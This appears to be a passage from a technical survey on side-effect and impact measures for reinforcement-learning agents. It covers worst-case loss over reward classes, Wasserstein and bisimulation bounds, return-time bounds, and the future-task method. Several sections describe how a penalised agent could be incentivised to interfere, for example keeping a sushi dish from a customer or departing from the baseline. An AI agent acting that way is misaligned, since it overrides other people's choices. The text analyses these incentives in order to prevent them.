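Designers can do without a complete list of corners if they have enough policies to come close. Suppose they have stored some policies from s₀ and know that, for every w of length at most 1, the best stored policy falls short of the attainable value by at most ε. Let D be the greatest distance from a stored policy's features to K₁. Then

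D ≤ worst loss ≤ D + ε.

The left side holds because every stored policy is attainable. The right side holds because the stored policies understate attainable utility from s₀ by at most ε.

Optimistic linear support, the algorithm that Alegre and colleagues adapted, can supply such a collection. It begins with the rewards that put all their weight on one feature and then works through the corners where the best stored policy changes. It ranks these corners by an upper bound, equivalent to Nemecek and Parr's, on how much a new policy could improve on the stored ones. If no corner allows an improvement of more than ε, no reward in the class does, and designers can stop the search. They need to run it only from s₀, because the convex problem above handles s₁ without a second collection of policies.

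In Deep Sea Treasure, a small test world where a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it, solving three rewards was enough for GPI to reconstruct every other policy in the complete coverage set. However, this environment has only two features, and the search can't confirm that its collection is complete until it has examined the remaining corners.

Alegre and colleagues consider only non-negative weights that add up to 1. They say this loses no generality because rescaling a reward doesn't change its best policy, but positive rescaling can't make a negative weight positive. Designers can allow for negative weights by adding the negative of each feature as a separate feature, which increases the number of features from d to 2d. A weight vector of length 1 may then have to be divided by as much as √d to make its entries add up to 1, so a search tolerance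 of ε guarantees only a tolerance of ε · √d over the original class.

### Computing the sets for every state at once

A search from one baseline state has to start again when the agent moves to another. Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, compute the attainable sets of all states together. Their method extends value iteration, the standard way of solving an MDP by working backwards from later rewards, so that each state stores a set instead of a number. For features that depend only on the state, and with the scaling used here, the update is

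K(s) = convex hull, over all actions a, of (1 − γ) · φ(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · K(s′).

The sum is over next states s′, and a sum of sets contains every sum of one point from each set. Each action shifts and shrinks the sets of the states it leads to. The convex hull then combines the results, because the agent can choose one action or randomise among several.

The calculation starts with the origin as the only point in every set. Brantley and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the Hausdorff distance to the true sets by at most γ. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the error after k rounds is at most γᵏ. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes 44 rounds with γ = 0.9 and about 1,150 with γ = 0.996. An error of e in a set changes its support function by at most e, so an error of e in each of the two sets changes the worst loss by at most 2e.

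The corners are again the obstacle, because an exact representation of the sets can grow faster than exponentially with the number of rounds. In their experiments, Brantley and colleagues therefore chose 50, 100 or 175 random directions and stored only each set's most extreme point in each direction. They tested the method on an 18 × 18 gridworld with two features and on mountain-car, a standard problem about driving an underpowered car up a hill, which they divided into 144 states and described with nine features. Both experiments used γ = 0.9 and a known transition function.

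The researchers then measured the remaining error in directions that the algorithm hadn't used. The error levelled off above zero. It was lower when they stored more points, and higher in problems with more features or less information about the current state. They concluded that the number of stored points is the tightest limit on scaling.

If the approximation to K₁ is too small, the agent seems to have fewer options after the action than it really has, so the computed loss is too high. For an impact guarantee, this error is safe except that it may block a harmless action. If the approximation to K₀ is too small, the computation may miss an option that the action destroys, and so understate the loss.

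Brantley and colleagues provide a way to correct for missing points. They prove an error bound for problems in which the agent can always stop, using a version of the algorithm that never replaces a stored point with a worse one. If the sets it converges to differ by at most ε from their own exact update, they lie within ε/(1 − γ) of the true sets. This bound is 10ε in their experiments but 250ε with γ = 0.996. Designers could add it to the computed loss, but they would first need a reliable value for ε. The experiments estimated the update error in sampled directions. Each direction amounts to a random linear reward, so the estimate can miss a narrow corner just as a random auxiliary reward can miss outcome c.

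### Finding the worst reward is easier than finding the worst loss

Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, work on a problem that sounds almost the same. They want a small library of policies that does as well as possible under whichever linear reward is worst for it. If the policies in the library have average features x₁ to xₙ, the worst reward is the solution of

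minimise, over |w| ≤ 1, the largest of w · x₁, …, w · xₙ.

Minimizing the maximum of several linear functions over a ball is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. Computing the worst loss instead requires maximizing h(K₀, w) − h(K₁, w), a difference of two convex functions. This difference can have several local maxima, and finding one does not show whether another is higher.

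The worst value for the library is minus the distance from the origin to the nearest point of the polytope that its policies span, or zero if the origin lies inside. The nearest point is easy to find because the polytope is convex. The worst loss depends instead on the farthest point, and finding that point is the problem that König's reduction uses.

Zahavy and colleagues turn the easy problem into an algorithm. They start a library with the best policy for one random reward. Each round, they find the worst reward for the library, solve it with ordinary reinforcement learning, and add the resulting policy. They prove that the worst value strictly improves every round until no single policy can improve it. In a 10 × 10 gridworld, four policies chosen this way reached an average value of 0.1 on 500 random test rewards, while two simpler selection methods needed seven and nine policies to reach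 the same value. In Deep Sea Treasure, however, Alegre and colleagues found that the algorithm learned no further policies once it had solved the reward with the lowest attainable value, which left the library incomplete.

An agent's worst attainable value is also a poor measure of how much an action destroys. In the three-outcome example, the point of K₀ nearest the origin is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so the worst attainable value before the action is −1/√3, or about −0.58. After the action it is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The drop is only 0.13, but the worst loss is 1.22. The two worst values come from different rewards, and neither is the reward that loses the most. In general, the drop in worst attainable value never exceeds the worst loss, but it can be far smaller.

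A simple local search can still look for large losses directly. It starts with some weights w and finds the best policy from s₀ under them, with features x. It then finds the point y in K₁ nearest to x and replaces w with the direction from y to x. The new loss is at least |x − y|, which is at least the old loss, so the loss never decreases. Each round requires finding the best policy for one reward and solving one convex problem.

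Starting from (0, 0, 1) in the example, the search finds outcome c, measures its distance to the surviving edge, and arrives at the worst weights in one round. Starting from (1, 0, 0), it finds outcome a, which the agent can still attain, so the distance is zero and the search stops without finding any loss. Such a search can therefore show that an action is harmful, but not that it is safe.

### Splitting the weights into regions

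A certificate needs an upper bound that covers every reward, and designers can tighten it by dividing the weights into regions. This is a form of branch and bound, a common method for optimisation problems with several peaks. The largest loss at any reward tested so far is a lower bound on the worst loss. In each region, the linear-program certificate gives an upper bound, calculated from the solved rewards at the region's corners. Designers discard any region whose upper bound doesn't exceed the largest loss found so far, because it can't contain a larger one. They split the region with the highest remaining upper bound by solving another reward inside it.

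Suppose that outcomes a, b and c are worth 1, 0 and 0.9 under one reward and 0, 0.6 and 0.6 under another, and that the action destroys c. This causes no loss under either reward. Under a mixture with share m of the first reward, the outcomes are worth m, 0.6 − 0.6m and 0.6 + 0.3m.

| Rewards solved | Region of m | Upper bound in region | Largest loss found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 and m = 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.375 | 0 |
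| also m = 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.3375 | 0.25 |
| also m = 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| also m = 0.375 | 0 to 0.5, now split at 0.375 | 0.3375 | 0.3375 |

After solving the third reward, designers can discard the right half, because no mixture in it has a loss above the 0.25 they have already found. In the left half, the certificate reaches its maximum at m = 0.375. Solving that mixture gives a loss of 0.3375, which equals the upper bound, so the search ends after four solved rewards.

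A verifier can often stop before finding the exact worst loss, because it only has to decide whether that loss is below some limit. With a limit of 0.4, the first row is enough to prove that the action is acceptable. With a limit of 0.2, the mixture at m = 0.5 is a counterexample.

To cover all linear rewards, designers can start by treating each of the d features and its negative as a reward and solving all 2d of them. Every linear reward is a non-negative combination of d of these rewards, one for each feature. The choice of signs divides the weight vectors into 2ᵈ regions, which is eight for three features and 1,024 for ten.

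Splitting also removes the false alarm under −r₁ − r₂, where the certified loss was 1 although destroying c causes no loss. Once designers solve −r₁ − r₂ and split the region there, the certified loss falls to 0 for every reward between −r₁ and −r₂.

The upper and lower bounds converge as the regions shrink, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of features. Because the problem is NP-hard, probably no refinement of the method can prevent this growth in every environment. If designers stop the search early, they still have a valid upper bound.

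### When the agent has to learn how its world works

All these methods require the transition function. If the agent has to estimate it from experience, designers need enough data to trust the estimated attainable sets in every direction at once. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for episodes of H steps in an environment with S states and A actions. The agent first explores without any reward, and someone then chooses the rewards, possibly after seeing the data.

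In their algorithm, the agent uses one state indicator after another as its reward and learns how to reach each state at each step of the episode. It then runs randomly chosen policies from those it has learned and estimates the transition probabilities from the transitions it observes. States that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability hardly affect any value, so the algorithm can ignore them. With enough episodes, the estimated value of every policy under every reward is, with high probability, within ε of the true value. Estimated attainable utilities are then also within ε, and an estimated loss between two starting states is off by at most 2ε, in units of total reward per episode.

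Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much exploration an agent needs to find near-optimal policies for N tasks instead of for all possible rewards. Leaving out constants, other logarithmic factors and lower-order terms, the two papers give these numbers of episodes:

| Guarantee | Episodes sufficient | Episodes necessary |
|---|---|---|
| N tasks | H⁵ · S · A · log N / ε² | H² · S · A · log N / ε² |
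| Every reward | H⁵ · S² · A / ε² | H² · S² · A / ε² |

Covering every reward multiplies the sufficient number of episodes by S / log N. In an environment with 10,000 states, that is about 3,000 times as many episodes as thirty rewards require. Large finite sets need surprisingly few extra episodes, because the sufficient number grows only with the logarithm of the number of rewards. A cover of 21¹⁰ linear rewards, enough for ten features at a spacing of 0.1, needs only about nine times as many episodes as thirty rewards do. For linear classes with a moderate number of features, computation is therefore likely to become a problem before data does.

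Later work mainly reduced the dependence on H. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) improves on the upper bound from Jin and colleagues with a simpler algorithm. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists improved rates for all rewards, but they still grow with S². *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses largely the same proof for given rewards and for all rewards. For all rewards, the proof needs a stronger statistical bound that holds for every possible value function at once.

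Features can remove the dependence of the data requirement on the number of states, but only under further assumptions. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2020) gives an algorithm whose data requirement depends on the number of features and the horizon, not on the number of states or actions. The algorithm requires both the transition probabilities and the rewards to be linear in the features. If only the optimal Q function is linear, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially. For linear mixture MDPs, where the transition function is a weighted combination of known ones, *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves that about H⁵d²/ε² episodes are enough and at least about H²d/ε² are necessary. Linear rewards alone do not guarantee any of these conditions on the dynamics.

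This kind of exploration also conflicts with the purpose of an impact guarantee. To estimate K₁, the agent has to start many episodes from s₁, which means repeating the action under test many times. Jin and colleagues' algorithm is designed to reach every state it can, including those in which the vase is broken. Designers would have to run it in a simulator or with expendable equipment, and the guarantee would then depend on how closely the simulator or test site matches the place where the agent will work.

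## Lipschitz rewards and all bounded rewards

A linear reward can only express a preference for more or less of each feature. It can't describe a grower who wants a greenhouse at 20 degrees, because a linear reward that rises up to 20 degrees keeps rising at 40. A Lipschitz reward can have its peak anywhere, as long as states with similar features get similar rewards. Formally, R is 1-Lipschitz if

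|R(s) − R(t)| ≤ d(s, t) for all states s and t,

where d(s, t) is the distance between the feature lists φ(s) and φ(t). If rewards may change K times as fast, the worst loss is K times as large, so it is enough to study K = 1. Every linear reward whose weight vector has length at most 1 is 1-Lipschitz, so the worst loss over this class is at least as large as the worst linear loss.

### The cost of moving one distribution onto another

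A policy's average features determine its value under every linear reward, but not under every Lipschitz reward. A greenhouse that spends half its time at 10 degrees and half at 30 has the same average temperature as one that stays at 20, but the grower would accept only the steady one. Comparing policies under Lipschitz rewards therefore requires their whole occupancy measures μ, where μ(s) is the discounted share of time a policy spends in state s, whatever action it takes there.

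The Wasserstein distance treats two occupancy measures μ and ν as piles of earth, each with a total mass of 1. It is the least cost of reshaping the first pile into the second, when moving a mass m over a distance d costs m · d. If T(s, t) is the mass that goes from s to t, then

W(μ, ν) = the minimum of Σ T(s, t) · d(s, t),

where the masses leaving each s add up to μ(s) and those arriving at each t add up to ν(t). In the greenhouse, half of the mass at 20 degrees has to move down by 10 and the other half up by 10, so the distance is 10 degrees even though the averages agree.

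A theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality connects this cost to rewards:

W(μ, ν) = the maximum of Σ R(s) · (μ(s) − ν(s)) over all 1-Lipschitz rewards R.

For any transport plan T, the sum on the right equals Σ T(s, t) · (R(s) − R(t)). Each difference R(s) − R(t) is at most d(s, t), so the sum can't exceed the cost of the plan. By linear programming duality, some reward makes the sum equal to the minimum cost over all plans. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) write out both linear programs in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, for the case where distances are at most 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

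### The worst loss over Lipschitz rewards

Write M₀ for the set of occupancy measures attainable from the baseline state s₀, and M₁ for those attainable from s₁, the state after the action. A policy with occupancy measure μ is worth Σ R(s) · μ(s), so

L(R) = max over μ in M₀ of (min over ν in M₁ of Σ R(s) · (μ(s) − ν(s))).

The 1-Lipschitz rewards form a convex set, so for a fixed μ the maximum over R and the minimum over ν can trade places, as they did for linear rewards. Fixing R at 0 in one state keeps the set of rewards bounded and doesn't change the sum, because μ and ν both total 1. By duality, the inner maximum is now W(μ, ν), and

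worst loss = max over μ in M₀ of (min over ν in M₁ of W(μ, ν)).

The worst loss is therefore the largest Wasserstein distance from an occupancy measure attainable before the action to the nearest one attainable after it. The identity for linear rewards has the same form, with average features in place of occupancy measures. *Algorithms for Game Metrics* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2008) uses a similar exchange for a single step of a game or an MDP. It starts from a maximum over functions and moves and a minimum over replies, and duality turns this into a problem that linear programming can solve.

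The identity works as a test of substitutes. For everything the agent could have done before the action, it measures how far away the closest surviving replacement is. Suppose the agent can settle permanently in any of three outcomes, which differ in one feature, and an action destroys one of them:

| Outcomes | Destroyed | Worst linear loss | Worst Lipschitz loss | Worst loss, any reward in [0, 1] |
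|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 and 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the outcome at 1 is a close substitute for the one at 1.2, so no 1-Lipschitz reward loses more than 0.2. In the second row, the nearest substitute is 9 away, and the reward R(x) = x loses 9.

Linear rewards lose nothing in the third row, because the best outcome for a linear reward is always at one end. Splitting time equally between 0 and 1 gives the same average features as staying at 0.5. But the reward 0.5 − |x − 0.5|, which is 0.5 in the middle and 0 at both ends, loses 0.5. The Wasserstein distance reflects this loss because all the mass at 0.5 must move 0.5 to reach either end.

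The last column covers all rewards between 0 and 1, however abruptly they change. One such reward is 1 in the destroyed outcome and 0 everywhere else, so having a close substitute makes no difference.

For a given μ, finding the nearest ν in M₁ is a linear program whose unknowns are the transport plan and the occupancy measure ν. As with linear rewards, the μ farthest from M₁ comes from a deterministic policy, and there may be too many deterministic policies to check.

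The worst loss is easier to compute, however, when the action puts the agent permanently in one state z, for example by shutting it down. The only occupancy measure left then has all its mass on z, and the transport distance from μ to it is Σ μ(s) · d(s, z), which is the value of μ under the reward d(s, z). The worst loss is therefore (1 − γ) times the attainable utility of "distance from z", so solving this one auxiliary reward gives an exact result for the whole class. For linear rewards, the same kind of action was enough to make the exact problem NP-hard. Since the Lipschitz class contains the linear one, its worst loss is also an upper bound for linear rewards.

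### Why covers grow so fast

The covering argument for linear rewards also applies to Lipschitz rewards, but it needs far more test rewards. A linear reward has only d weights, while a Lipschitz reward can rise or fall independently in every small region of feature space.

If the states' features fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a cover with spacing η = 0.1 needs at least 2^(4ᵈ) test rewards. The cube can be divided into 4ᵈ smaller cubes with sides of 0.25. A reward with slopes of at most 1 can be 0 on all the boundaries between the small cubes and have either a peak of +0.125 or a dip of −0.125 at the centre of each one. Choosing a peak or a dip for each small cube gives 2^(4ᵈ) different rewards. Any two of them differ by 0.25 at some centre, so no test reward is within 0.1 of both, and each needs its own test reward.

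| Features d | Necessary for linear rewards | Necessary for Lipschitz rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 100 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 10³¹⁵'⁶⁵² |

Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its loss, so designers could need somewhat fewer auxiliary rewards. For three features, the same construction with equal numbers of peaks and dips shows that they still need more than 10¹⁸.

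This kind of counting goes back to Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov, and *On the convergence of maximum variance unfolding* (2012) repeats their construction of a cover. The construction divides the space into small cubes and approximates each function by a constant on each cube. A Lipschitz function can't change much between neighbouring cubes, so once one value is fixed, only a few choices remain for the next. The size of the cover is roughly a constant raised to the power of the number of cubes. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) makes the same comparison as the table. The logarithm of the cover's size grows linearly with d for a unit ball and exponentially for Lipschitz functions.

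With a single feature, a cover is still practical. For η = 0.1, designers can use the rewards that start at 0 and rise or fall with slope 1 on each of ten intervals. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such rewards, and every 1-Lipschitz reward that starts at 0 stays within 0.1 of at least one of them. With three or more features, designers need a method that doesn't list rewards.

### What state-similarity metrics can supply

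Researchers have developed several ways to measure how similar two states of an MDP are, mostly in order to merge similar states and plan in a smaller model. The best known is the bisimulation metric. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. The metric of Ferns and colleagues turns this yes-or-no relation into a distance:

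D(s, t) = max over actions a of ((1 − γ) · |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W(next states from s, next states from t)),

where W is the Wasserstein distance computed with D itself. Repeated application of the formula, starting from zero, converges to the right distances. They prove that the attainable utilities of s and t, multiplied by 1 − γ, differ by at most D(s, t).

This holds only for the one reward used to compute D, although it resembles an impact guarantee. For example, two states can be bisimilar under a reward for chairs but very different under a reward for tables. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the idea to states of two different MDPs, but each MDP still includes its own reward.

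To cover every 1-Lipschitz reward at once, one can replace the difference in rewards with the distance in features, which is the largest difference that any reward in the class allows. It also helps to let the agent respond with a different action. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, describe such metrics as games between a challenger and a matcher. In the directed version, the challenger always acts from the first state, and the matcher tries to keep up from the second. With feature distances, the game gives

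D(s, t) = max over a of (min over b of ((1 − γ) · d(s, t) + γ · W(next states from s under a, next states from t under b))).

Then L(R) ≤ D(s₀, s₁) for every 1-Lipschitz R. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. If D limits how much better the challenger can do from the next pair of states, then one more step adds at most (1 − γ) · d(s, t) to the gap. The bound is one-sided. This suits a guarantee about losses because an action that only adds options shouldn't fail the test.

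This calculation is often more practical than the exact identity. Each round solves a transport problem for every pair of states and every pair of actions, without needing a list of policies. It also gives a bound for every possible baseline state and outcome at once. But it is still slow. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) gives a computation time for the bisimulation metric that grows with the fifth power of the number of states. Zurek and colleagues found that, on ten randomly generated MDPs, strategy iteration, a standard algorithm for games, needed many fewer rounds than applying the formula repeatedly.

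The main weakness is that the matcher has to keep up at every step, while the exact worst loss depends only on the share of time spent in each state. Suppose a shuttle alternates between stations x and y, which are 1 apart, and an action puts it one step out of phase. The matcher is then always at the wrong station, so D = 1. But the shuttle spends about half its time at each station, and the exact worst loss is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), or about 0.015 with γ = 0.97.

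Le Lan and colleagues also call the original bisimulation metric conservative. They tested several metrics on 100 random MDPs with 200 states each, estimating each state's attainable utility from that of the nearest state whose value they knew. The lax bisimulation metric, which can match different actions in the two states, did substantially better than the metrics that compare the same action in both. An agent that has damaged one machine may be able to get the same result with another, so an impact guarantee should also allow for different actions.

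*Game Refinement Relations and Metrics* (2008) contains an older class-wide result, from research on verifying games. It defines the distance between two states as the largest difference between them over all properties in the quantitative μ-calculus, a formal language that can express, for example, the highest probability of reaching a set of states. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this distance also bounds the difference in discounted value when the reward is one of the observed variables. Their proof uses only the fact that the reward differs between two states by no more than the variable that differs most, so it extends to every reward that is 1-Lipschitz in this sense and stays within the variables' range. The bound is just as loose for the shuttle, because two states that look completely different are at distance 1 however soon their futures converge. Discounting the distance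 doesn't solve this, because the discounted distance isn't a valid bound. In a counterexample from the same paper, it is 2.7 between two states whose values differ by 2.71.

In some environments the distance between s₀ and s₁ is enough by itself. Suppose that one step can increase the distance between two states by at most a factor of ℓ when the agent takes the same action in both. Le Lan and colleagues show that attainable utility is then Lipschitz if γℓ < 1. Adding up the discounted differences gives

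L(R) ≤ (1 − γ)/(1 − γℓ) · d(s₀, s₁) for every 1-Lipschitz R.

For ℓ = 1, the loss is at most the change in features the action causes. With γ = 0.97 and ℓ = 1.02, the bound is 2.8 times that change, and above ℓ ≈ 1.03 the formula gives no bound. Many side effects have ℓ above this limit. For example, a vase one millimetre from falling and a vase that has begun to fall are in almost the same state, but a moment later their states are far apart. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for the value of a fixed policy. Its condition is stricter because the policy may react differently in two similar states.

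### All rewards between 0 and 1

If every two different states are at distance 1, the Lipschitz condition requires only that the rewards of any two states differ by at most 1. Up to an added constant, the class then contains every reward function with values between 0 and 1. As *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) points out, the Wasserstein distance becomes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |μ(s) − ν(s)| over all states. The worst loss is then the largest share of its discounted time that the agent could have spent in a way it can no longer match.

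There is a simpler bound if the agent can undo its action. The argument that limits the loss to 1 − γᵏ after a certain return in k steps also works when the length of the trip is random. Suppose some policy takes the agent from s₁ back to s₀ after τ steps, and count γ^τ as 0 if it never gets back. It collects at least 0 on the way, so

V(R, s₁) ≥ E[γ^τ] · V(R, s₀),

where E[γ^τ] is the expected discount over the return trip. Subtracting from V(R, s₀) and multiplying by 1 − γ gives

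L(R) ≤ (1 − E[γ^τ]) · (1 − γ) · V(R, s₀) ≤ 1 − E[γ^τ],

because a reward of at most 1 per step can't be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). This holds for every reward between 0 and 1, whether or not anybody has features that describe it.

The best return policy maximizes E[γ^τ], and this maximum is the reachability of s₀ from s₁, as defined in relative reachability. Designers can compute it by optimizing only one auxiliary reward, which is 1 when the agent first reaches s₀. If the agent can stay in s₀ forever, the bound is exact, because the reward that is 1 in s₀ and 0 elsewhere loses exactly 1 − E[γ^τ]. A single well-chosen auxiliary reward therefore gives the worst loss over the entire class.

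Proposition 1 in the SafeLife paper, by Turner and colleagues, is the two-sided version for trips of fixed length. If two states can reach each other in k₁ and k₂ steps, their attainable utilities under any reward in [0, 1] differ by at most

(1 − γ^max(k₁, k₂)) / (1 − γ).

If only losses count, the bound depends only on how many steps the return takes. With SafeLife's discount of 0.97 and a return in five steps, the loss is at most 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. The limit rises to about 50% at 23 steps and 95% at 100 steps. Turner and colleagues use the proposition to explain why an AUP agent could push crates around and put them back later with little penalty, while the agent penalised for every changed cell was more constrained.

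The version with E[γ^τ] also works when no deadline is certain. Suppose each attempt to return takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.2, so returning takes five steps on average. The proposition doesn't apply, because the agent might fail any number of times, but the loss is still at most 13%. In general, a return that takes k steps on average never gives a worse bound than one that always takes exactly k. A small risk of permanent failure weakens the guarantee. If the agent returns in five steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise never returns, the bound rises from 14% to 23%.

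### When the agent cannot return

The return-time bound is 1 whenever return is impossible, even if the agent has lost very little. An agent that eats one grape from a warehouse of a million can never restore the exact baseline state, so its bound is the same as if it had burned down the warehouse. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irreversible dynamics often prevent the agent from preserving its ability to reach the initial state. In SafeLife's append-spawn levels, where new cells keep appearing at random, even an agent that does nothing may never see the same screen twice.

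In the grape example, the bound is correct if the million grapes would otherwise have stayed there, because some reward in the class is 1 only while there are exactly a million grapes, and all of that reward is lost. Most people would find this a strange thing to want, but "all rewards in [0, 1]" includes it. The Lipschitz class excludes it if the feature is the fraction of grapes left, because 999,999 grapes must then be worth almost as much as a million. Ferns and colleagues saw a similar all-or-nothing effect when they merged states in a 5 × 5 grid. At high discount factors, a metric based on total variation switched abruptly from merging no states to merging them all, while the Wasserstein version changed more gradually.

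In other cases the bound is loose. Suppose an agent is about to board a train, and its action only moves it from one door to another. The train then leaves, and the agent never returns to the platform. The return-time bound is 1, but both doors lead to the same carriage one step later, so the loss is at most 1 − γ, or 3%, under any reward. An agent that never returns to s₀ may still be able to catch up with any course it would have taken from there. If this takes τ steps, the two futures are identical from then on, and the loss is again at most 1 − E[γ^τ].

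Zurek and colleagues use this kind of pursuit to study rewards without discounting, where a permanent difference between two futures can add up to infinity. They prove that their directed metric stays finite if the agent can travel between any two states, apart from some that it eventually leaves for good, and if every action has some chance of leaving the state unchanged. That chance of standing still gives the pursuer time to catch up. Even under these conditions, the symmetric lax metric can be infinite. In one example, agents can only wait or move counterclockwise around a circle, and the challenger chooses at each turn which position to control. Whenever the pursuer gets close from behind, the challenger switches positions, so the two never meet. Permanent damage can violate the condition on travel, so the theorem does not cover it in general.

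Designers can combine an approximate return with a substitute. Suppose the agent has broken a vase and can replace it within five steps with a similar one, and that the state with the new vase loses at most 0.2 relative to s₀ for every Lipschitz reward between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.97, the agent keeps at least 0.97⁵ of what it could attain with the new vase, so the total loss is at most

(1 − 0.97⁵) + 0.97⁵ · 0.2 ≈ 0.31.

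The return-time bound alone would be 1, because the original vase is gone.

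## How the future-task method's distribution over goals compares

The return-time bound uses only one goal, getting back to the baseline state, to limit the loss under every reward between 0 and 1. The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues includes this goal along with the goal of reaching every other state, all weighted equally. This makes it much more sensitive to a broken vase than AUP's uniform random rewards are. But the result is still an average, which gives little information about any one goal when there are a thousand of them.

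### A hypothetical next task

The method assumes that the agent will get a second, unknown task in the same environment, and that nobody tidies up in between. At each step of the current task, the agent works out how well placed it is for the next one:

1. It treats 1 − γ as the probability that the current task ends at this step and the next one begins.
2. It draws the next task i from the future-task distribution F. Krakovna and colleagues make F uniform, so with |S| states each task has probability 1/|S|.
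3. The task is to get from the current state to one particular goal state gᵢ. Reaching gᵢ pays 1 and ends the task, and no other state pays anything.
4. The value of the task is the expected discount over the trip, Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)], where Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps from s to gᵢ under the best policy.

On top of its ordinary reward, the agent then receives

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s),

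where D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. With γ = 0.99, a goal five steps away is worth 0.95 and an unreachable goal is worth 0. Breaking a vase lowers r_aux because every goal with an intact vase becomes unreachable.

The number β sets how much future tasks matter relative to the current one. A NeurIPS reviewer of Krakovna and colleagues' paper worried that the agent would never cook eggs for breakfast, since somebody might want them for a cake later. This does happen if β is high enough, so the researchers use the highest β that still lets the agent complete its current task.

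### When the distribution decides whether the agent interferes

This basic version gives the agent a reason to stop other people from using things up. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a two-state environment. In their sushi example, the dish is on the belt in state 0, and the customer has eaten it in state 1. The baseline policy lets the customer eat. The agent can instead keep the dish away from the customer and stay in state 0 indefinitely, but once the dish is eaten, nobody can bring it back.

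From state 0, the agent is already at goal 0 and can reach goal 1 in one step, so its average value is F(0) + γF(1). From state 1 it can reach only goal 1, so the average is F(1). It does better by keeping the dish if

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1).

A uniform distribution always satisfies this condition. With γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless goal 1 is at least 100 times as likely as goal 0. Designers could in principle prevent interference by choosing F, but they would have to know in advance that hardly anybody will ask for the dish.

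### Waiting for a reference agent

The full method uses the baseline as a filter instead. After T steps of the current task, the agent works out the state s′ that the baseline policy would have reached in the same T steps from the start. It then imagines two agents pursuing the sampled goal, itself from its current state s and a reference agent from s′. Whichever arrives first has to wait, and the reward comes only when both are there. The value of the task becomes

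Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))].

The agent gets no reward for a goal that the reference agent can't reach. In the sushi example, the baseline leads to state 1, so goal 0 contributes nothing. Goal 1 is worth γ to an agent that kept the dish and 1 to an agent that let the customer eat, so interfering doesn't increase the reward under any F. In any deterministic environment, no policy gets more of this reward than the baseline policy, because waiting for the reference agent can only increase the time it takes to reach a goal.

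In a deterministic environment, Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′) are fixed numbers n and n′, and the value is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. Subtracting it from the reference agent's own value gives

γⁿ′ − min(γⁿ, γⁿ′) = max(0, γⁿ′ − γⁿ),

which is the drop in reachability of one state. With F uniform, the average over goals is the relative reachability penalty that Krakovna and colleagues had proposed two years earlier. The reference agent's value depends only on what would have happened by default, so the agent can't influence it, and the two methods create the same incentives. They time the penalty slightly differently. Relative reachability charges the full penalty at every step, which gives the agent an extra reason to finish quickly, while the future-task method multiplies it by 1 − γ until the task ends.

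The incentives are identical only if the baseline runs from the beginning of the episode. With AUP's stepwise baseline, the agent's own actions would affect the reference agent's value, and the agent would again have a reason to save the sushi. But running the baseline from the beginning brings back the incentive to return a rescued vase to the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues would handle that by having the task reward the agent for every state in which the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that she no longer favoured the stepwise baseline but wasn't satisfied with the alternative either. A world in which the agent never did anything becomes less relevant the longer the agent has been at work.

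If outcomes are random, the filter can cause interference. Suppose a trip from the baseline state to some goal takes either 1 step or 11 steps, with equal probability. An agent that follows the baseline and the reference agent each make this trip, with independent travel times, and only the slower trip counts. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted value is about 0.92. If the agent first ensures that its own trip will take 1 step, the value rises to about 0.94, so it has a reason to depart from the baseline even when it has no task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the two agents under the same random events, for example by using the same random seed, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulation.

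### Results with ten sampled tasks

The 2020 experiments used Q-learning agents in five small gridworlds. In Sushi, the agent could take the dish off the belt. In Vase, a vase stood on the shortest path, and in Box, taking the shortest path meant pushing a box into a corner. In the two Soko-coin levels, the agent collected two or three coins with an equal number of boxes in the way. The agents approximated the average over goals with a sample of ten possible future tasks.

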